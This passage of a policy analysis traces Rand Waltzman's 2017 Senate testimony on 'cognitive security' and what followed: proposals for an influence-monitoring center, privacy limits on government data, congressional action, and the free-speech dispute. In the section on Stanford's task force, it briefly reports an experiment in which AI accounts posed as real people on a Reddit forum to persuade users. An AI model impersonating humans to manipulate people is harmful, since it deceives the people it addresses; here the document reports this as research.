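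Waltzman did not say who would make that judgement, what evidence an alert would need, or how someone accused in an alert could appeal. The 2014 call for papers had asked for "A Code of Ethics of Social Shaping and Social Hacking", but nothing like it appears among the six functions.

Waltzman also did not limit the response team to foreign campaigns. Even a team with that limit would have had difficulty avoiding domestic speech. Watts told the senators that Russian operations work partly through Americans who repeat Russian material without knowing where it comes from, so an alert about that material would also cover their posts. The First Amendment restrains the government, so a private center would be free to publish its opinion of a message. The arrangement would be harder to defend legally if the government paid the center and officials then pressed platforms to act on its warnings.

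Keeping the center out of operations might not have protected it from political attack either. *Written evidence submitted by Nina Jankowicz* reports that opponents called a later federal board a "Ministry of Truth" within hours of its launch, although the board had no operational authority or budget.

Narrower designs would reduce the problem. Watts suggested that the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security each run a website to rebut false claims about events they could document. When Russian outlets reported a siege at Incirlik, a Turkish air base that US forces use, officials could have shown live footage of the base. He also wanted an independent agency to score news outlets for accuracy, although he roughly estimated that RT was 70 per cent true, not much worse than some mainstream outlets. Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar, proposed a smaller audience, arguing in the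 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Congressional testimony* that the Pentagon is well placed to protect the armed forces and their families.

### The legal study and the dispute over data

Waltzman's second request was for an organisation like the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment to study which laws and policies (including limits on agencies' authority) make operations in the information environment difficult or impossible, how the government could update them, and what organisation it would need to manage cognitive security. Asking how to update the rules assumes that they are out of date. Waltzman did not ask what the existing limits protect, which a fair study would have to consider before recommending changes.

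The question about organisation had support at the hearing. Michael Lumpkin said Congress had told the Global Engagement Center to lead the government's work against foreign propaganda, but in practice it could only make suggestions to other agencies. Its budget was below $40 million. He also complained that long compliance procedures delayed new tools for analysing social media. These are mostly problems of rank, money and administration, which Congress could address without weakening anyone's privacy. *"Cognitive Warfare" fails the cognitive test*, on the blog mountainrunner, also blames the executive branch for neglecting a threat that Congress had recognised in the 1940s.

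Waltzman's main legal complaint, unchanged since his 2015 brief, was that adversaries could freely use public social media data while American officials could not. He did not raise it at the hearing, but he repeated it to the journalist Tamlin Magee (2018). As an example, he said that staff at the Global Engagement Center could see only a cleaned version of the data without account names, could not download data directly and had to put their name to everything they published. He asked how they could write a message without knowing who would read it.

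He exaggerated the contrast. Platforms restricted outsiders too, and federal agencies did have some access. In 2016 Twitter stopped US intelligence agencies from using Dataminr, a service that searched its full stream of public posts, but later that year the FBI hired the same company. His point was still a serious one, because foreign operators pose as Americans, and an analyst who isn't allowed to examine American accounts cannot find the impostors among them.

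For the same reason, a search for impostors would also collect the opinions of many real Americans. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions such as authorised law enforcement. Congress passed it after learning that Army intelligence had kept files on civilian protesters. Storing even public posts can harm the people who wrote them, because the government can combine the posts with other records and has powers over the writers that an advertiser lacks. People may also say less if they expect officials to keep their posts.

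Waltzman blamed some of the caution on Total Information Awareness, a DARPA project begun in 2002 to search for terrorists by combining data from many sources. Congress cut off its funding in 2003 after an outcry over privacy. He told Magee that he was still working in its "shadow" when he ran SMISC almost ten years later, and he praised Singapore for building a similar system in its prime minister's office. But elected representatives had judged that the surveillance went too far, and Singapore's willingness to accept such a system does little to show that they were wrong.

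A compromise is possible for at least some of the work. If a platform replaced each account name with a consistent code, analysts could still see hundreds of accounts posting the same text at the same moment, and could seek permission to identify only those accounts. They could not use the data to tailor messages to named people, which is the use that most worries privacy advocates.

Outside researchers can also do part of the job. Watts said that he and his colleagues had traced the Russian operation with home computers and credit cards, and that he found such work easier at home than in government. This is a good argument for putting the center outside government. Congress would still have to decide what the center could pass on to the agencies that paid for it. Otherwise, those agencies could use a contractor to obtain records that the law forbids them to keep.

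## How was the testimony received, and what came of it?

### In the hearing room

Of the other witnesses, only Chris Inglis built on Waltzman's written statement. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, Inglis credited the statement with describing three levels of cyberspace and said he would "take some liberties" with the idea. He put infrastructure, and perhaps data, at the bottom, the meaning of the content in the middle, and people's confidence in both at the top. He said information warfare is a conflict of ideas at the top level, and he wanted to keep it distinct from cyber warfare.

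Waltzman's printed statement divides the information environment into two dimensions, technical and psychosocial, rather than these three levels, so Inglis may have supplied most of the scheme himself. But Inglis shared Waltzman's main point, that people are part of what needs defending.

Clint Watts disagreed with much of Waltzman's approach, though he never mentioned Waltzman by name. Waltzman had asked for "a different set of supporting technologies". Watts called cyber influence "a human challenge, not a technical one" and told the senators to put tasks first, then talent, then teamwork, and technology last. Watts's prepared statement contains the same criticisms, so he was probably not replying to anything Waltzman had just said.

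Watts thought Americans were so absorbed in social media that they overlooked the people who made Russian campaigns work. Some were politicians who repeated Russian material without realising it. Others sincerely shared Moscow's hostility to the European Union and NATO, and a few were agents who staged real events for others to publicise online. Watts had worked on American influence programs since 2005, and that experience made him doubt commercial software and whole-of-government planning. He said monitoring tools had missed the Arab Spring, the rise of the Islamic State and the 2016 operation. He would rather hire the people who had made fake news for advertising money, because they would know how to spot it.

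Waltzman and Watts disagreed less than this suggests. Waltzman wanted marketing people and political campaigners in his center, and Watts wanted software once the analysts knew what to look for. But Watts could point to a decade of disappointing purchases, while Waltzman named no tool that had exposed a live campaign. His assurance to the senators that "ways are available" is hard to accept on that evidence.

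The senators showed little interest in Waltzman's proposals. Bill Nelson said in his opening remarks that the witnesses' prepared statements confirmed how "ill-prepared" the country was. Mike Rounds then asked about deterrence and about protecting computer networks, the kind of defence Waltzman had just called insufficient. Nelson came closer to Waltzman's subject when he asked how to "inoculate the public", but only the other three witnesses answered.

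Waltzman spoke only twice during questions, once about companies that hide attacks from each other and once about rules that drive recruits away. He spoke the second time only because Rounds noticed that he had not had a turn. Nobody asked about the center, the information maps or the legal study. The senators may have lacked the time and background, since Rounds admitted near the end that most members "do not know much about cybersecurity" and were trying to learn.

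### Who cited him, and who only shared the term

People close to Waltzman were the first to spread the testimony. The Information Professionals Association, which he co-founded, published his opening statement. In November 2017 the University of Central Florida advertised a talk by him on the same subject as his Senate briefing, now titled "The Information Environmental Protection Agency". He now compared manipulation to pollution, from domestic as well as foreign sources, and called it an existential threat to democracy. The new title suggests a regulator, which would be very different from the nongovernmental center proposed in his testimony. The university's summary did not describe the agency's powers.

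The British technology site Techworld interviewed Waltzman in February 2018, and the interview survives as a repost on a strategy blog. The Information Professionals Association's *Dr Rand Waltzman in the news* linked to the original the day it appeared. The interviewer, Tamlin Magee, quoted the testimony at length but was uneasy about the center it proposed, which he said sounded like something paranoiacs had worried about for decades. Among scholars, Thompson and Guillory most clearly credited the testimony with popularising the term.

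Other people use the term "cognitive security" without mentioning Waltzman. Brian Pierce, a former director of the DARPA office that had run SMISC, proposed a "cognitive security proving ground" in the trade publication C4ISRNET in 2021. It would be a simulated environment where researchers could test defences on anything from one person to a large population. Government, industry and universities would work there on neutral terms, much as in Waltzman's center. A panel would advise on ethical and legal problems; Waltzman's plan had no such panel. Pierce did not cite the testimony, but his closed test environment resembles the one DARPA specified for SMISC in 2011, so he and Waltzman may both have been drawing on their old agency's work.

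The West Point definition that Allred and colleagues report is further from Waltzman's meaning because it does not require a large group. In *Inside the Gates*, published in the Air Force's journal, Hersch and McLain apply the term to Chinese political warfare. They want democracies to resist this warfare beyond the traditional military domains.

Yin and Heng, who direct the Cognitive Security Task Force at Stanford, explain their choice of the word "security" in *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI*. They first considered "cognitive liberty", "cognitive safety" and "mental privacy", but preferred "security" because in computing it implies constant attention to design, weaknesses and repair. Their main worry is AI that people talk to. They cite an experiment by University of Zurich researchers, whose AI accounts posed as real people on a Reddit debating forum and posted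 more than 1,000 comments in four months. The personalised comments earned far more points for persuasion than those of nearly all the human members. The task force plans to publish a list of features in AI products that someone could abuse, modelled on security engineers' lists of known software flaws.

Military writers and officials increasingly talk about "cognitive warfare". The Senate committee that heard Waltzman wrote in its report on the fiscal 2026 defense bill that the Pentagon lacked "strategic clarity" on the subject, according to HSToday's *Pentagon Lags Behind China in Realizing Strategies for Cognitive Warfare*. The resulting law required the Pentagon to define cognitive warfare and distinguish it from its existing information activities. *Defining Cognitive Warfare* (2026) responds with a definition centred on decision-making.

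The mountainrunner blogger thinks this effort is misplaced because new names and organisation charts would not fix what holds the government back. He was criticising a different author, but the objection also applies to Waltzman, who offered the senators a new name and a new organisation.

### The center that Congress ordered

Congress ordered something like the center Waltzman proposed. In June 2019 the Senate passed a provision for a body to track foreign influence operations on social media, with up to $30 million to establish it, according to Morning Consult's *Social Media Data Analysis Center Included in Senate's NDAA* (2019). The provision became section 5323 of the defense act for fiscal 2020, which allowed the director of national intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, to fund a Social Media Data and Threat Analysis Center "at an independent, nonprofit organization".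 In January 2021 Congress made the funding compulsory and set a deadline of 1 June 2021, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

Like Waltzman, Congress wanted a body outside government that would use public money to bring experts together and warn people about campaigns. Congress also filled some gaps in his plan. The center would deal only with foreign networks. It would have to publish its ethical standards, its rules for admitting researchers and the conditions under which it would pass information to the government. It would also have to agree with the social media companies on what data to share, so it would depend on their cooperation. Congress left out the training programs and most of the technology development Waltzman had wanted.

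These similarities do not show that the idea came from him. The reasons Congress gave in the law point to a different source, the Senate Intelligence Committee's work with outside analysts. The committee had given the analysts data from several platforms, which they used to expose Russian networks. The head of the National Security Agency, Paul Nakasone, said their reports had been "very, very helpful" to his staff. Congress mentioned neither cognitive security nor the 2017 hearing.

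The center seems never to have opened. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to write a cyber strategy, supported the plan but named a lack of trust as a main obstacle, according to MeriTalk's *Solarium Commission Makes Recommendations to Counter Disinformation*. The 2021 deadline has passed, no host organisation or director is publicly known, and the required quarterly public reports have not appeared. The requirement was still in the April 2026 text of the code in PolicyRisk's *Cooperative Actions to Detect and Counter Foreign Influence Operations*, although that text did not yet include changes from the fiscal 2026 defense act.

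In the same 2019 law, Congress created the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which did open. The director of national intelligence activated it in September 2022, almost three years later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community's Foreign Malign Influence Center*. The research service links the center's creation to the intelligence agencies' findings about Russia and the 2016 election. The center was an office inside the intelligence community, so it lacked the independence that Waltzman thought a center needed to be credible.

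The House also passed a defense bill that directed the Pentagon to fund university research on foreign influence operations, including those on social media. The Information Professionals Association reproduces the text in *Interesting sections of the recently passed House NDAA*. Funding this research is close to one of the six functions Waltzman gave his center, but many people were asking for such research by then.

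### The free-speech dispute

Since late 2024 the government has closed or cut several of the offices that did this work. The first was Michael Lumpkin's former office, the Global Engagement Center. It had about 120 staff and $61 million a year when it shut in December 2024, after Congress failed to extend its funding, according to the Black Belt News Network. In February 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, closed the smaller office that had replaced the Global Engagement Center.

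Republicans had accused the Global Engagement Center of helping to censor Americans. One of their main complaints was about its $100,000 grant to the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that rated American news sites and placed mostly conservative ones among the riskiest. The State Department said the grant had paid for work abroad. The dispute shows how hard it would have been to keep the news ratings that Watts proposed in 2017 out of party politics.

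In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she would cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its core functions elsewhere. Her office argued in ODNI's *Fact Sheet* that two other intelligence units already did the same monitoring and that the change would save at least $7 million a year. It also accused the previous administration of using the center and its predecessors to justify suppressing speech and censoring opponents.

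Its main example dates from October 2020, when Twitter blocked a New York Post story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter, a decision Twitter later admitted was a mistake. ODNI said the center's predecessor had coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google shortly beforehand on how they would respond to the story. But Donald Trump was president at the time, so the example does not show the Biden administration censoring anyone, and the Foreign Malign Influence Center did not open for another two years. The coordination also does not prove that officials asked Twitter to block the story.

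Just Security's *What Just Happened?* describes the center as the last government unit tracking foreign interference, which contradicts the claim that others were already doing its job. It adds that by law the center cannot formally close before 2028. According to Just Security, the center neither recommended censoring particular sources nor told citizens what to believe. That is a better answer to the charge of direct censorship than to the worry about informal pressure, because a platform may treat a quiet warning from an intelligence agency as an instruction even if nobody asks it to remove anything.

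In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court threw the case out because the plaintiffs had not shown a sufficient link between the officials' conduct and their own injuries, so it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

It seems to me that critics have the most reason to worry about private conversations between officials and platforms. Congress had already provided a partial remedy in section 5323 by requiring public rules for sharing information with the government. Closing the analysis offices does not provide that openness, and it removes people who might notice a foreign campaign.

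Waltzman's plan for a nongovernmental body would not have avoided the dispute. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied false election claims and reported some to platforms, faced lawsuits and congressional subpoenas. Stanford cut the group back sharply in 2024 but denied that it was dismantling it. A center funded entirely by the government for five years would have been an easier target.

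### The legal study and the White House post

Waltzman had named the Office of Net Assessment only as an example of who might study the laws that hamper information operations. There is no public sign that it did, but much of its work is classified, so a study could have gone unreported. A study there became less likely in March 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed and asked for a plan to rebuild it around his own priorities.

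Shawn Chenoweth, the first director of cognitive advantage at the National Security Council, which advises the president, sees the legal problem differently. In The Cipher Brief's *The Country's First Cognitive Advantage Chief*, he said he had generally not found "too many authority problems". In his experience, agencies almost always have a legal framework that lets them act, but they lack permission. If he is right, changing the law would achieve less than Waltzman hoped, because cautious superiors could still refuse.

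Chenoweth described his job as giving the president an "information option" alongside diplomacy, force and economic pressure. For example, his methods might help American negotiators obtain a base, or lead a terrorist suspect to a café where it would be easier to arrest him. This job has little to do with protecting the public. He said he dealt mainly with foreign audiences and that the government should not target Americans. Waltzman had also expected both attack and defence, but he wanted a center to defend people "both as individuals and collectively".

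Chenoweth estimated that China spends more than $48 billion a year on such activities, Russia about $2.6 billion and Iran about $1.8 billion, while the United States allocates perhaps $1.2 billion. He did not explain how he reached these figures, and the totals depend heavily on what one counts.

He was also wary of salesmen who promise that AI will supply insights when, as he put it, nobody has the data. Watts had made much the same complaint eight years earlier. Yin and Heng report that the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office has still started a project to detect hostile material, produce text, video and audio in response, and measure the effect in real time. The project would automate several steps of the campaign Waltzman described in 2017. Officials expect results in three to five years.

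### What Waltzman has said since

In the 2018 interview, Waltzman told Magee that the restrictions on the Global Engagement Center had left it "completely ineffective". He complained, among other things, that its staff had to sign what they published, but a government that hid its authorship would be using the same concealment he had warned the Senate about. He said the head of analytics at the CIA's open source center had agreed with him at a conference about the limits on data, so he was probably not alone in his frustration.

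He also raised a problem with his own information maps. Discussing fake public comments on American internet rules, he said investigators had traced many to Russian websites, but this did not prove the Russian government was involved. Governments, companies and politicians hire the same contractors, who "will work for anybody for a fee". A map could therefore show where a message came from without showing who had paid for it.

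Waltzman's example of a "spectacular" Chinese success was the Shanghai Disney Resort. He said that Disney's problems with permits and labour disappeared once it took a state-owned company as majority partner, and that its chief executive then promised to support the Chinese government. This may be effective influence, but it is ordinary commercial leverage. Cognitive security as he defined it, with its models of large groups online, would be of little use in understanding it.

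By 2020 Waltzman was comparing the threat to a chronic disease that people can manage but not cure, according to the Information Professionals Association's summary of its first podcast. Managing the threat is a more modest aim than his testimony suggested, and probably a more realistic one.

In May 2025 he turned to virtual reality in *Emerging Cognitive Threats* (Waltzman, 2025), written for the Pentagon's Irregular Warfare Center. He argues that people cannot make sound decisions without emotions, so an adversary can damage their judgement by manipulating their feelings. Virtual reality makes this easier because users feel that they are really present and that their virtual body is their own. Headset sensors that track eye movements, muscle tension and sweat could also show how a person feels from moment to moment, and software could adjust the scene for the greatest effect.

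Waltzman imagined a candidate addressing millions of people in virtual reality, with software slightly altering the candidate's face to resemble each viewer. The idea comes from experiments at Stanford in which researchers blended participants' features into photographs of politicians. Participants did not notice a blend of 40 per cent, and in one experiment the voting result shifted by 20 percentage points. The main study, which Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues published in 2008, found the strongest effects for unfamiliar candidates. Strong partisans did not respond to altered pictures of George W. Bush and John Kerry, and party and policy mattered more than facial resemblance.

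Waltzman's new proposals were narrower than those of 2017. He no longer called for a national center, and most of his advice concerned protecting troops. He wanted researchers to search the psychotherapy literature, since therapists already use virtual reality to provoke fear in a controlled way, and to compile a catalogue of manipulation techniques. The armed forces could then train their members to resist these techniques and set up units to respond. He had told the senators that the means of defence already existed, but in 2025 he wrote that nobody had worked out how to help users tell targeted persuasion from a chance encounter, even on ordinary social media.
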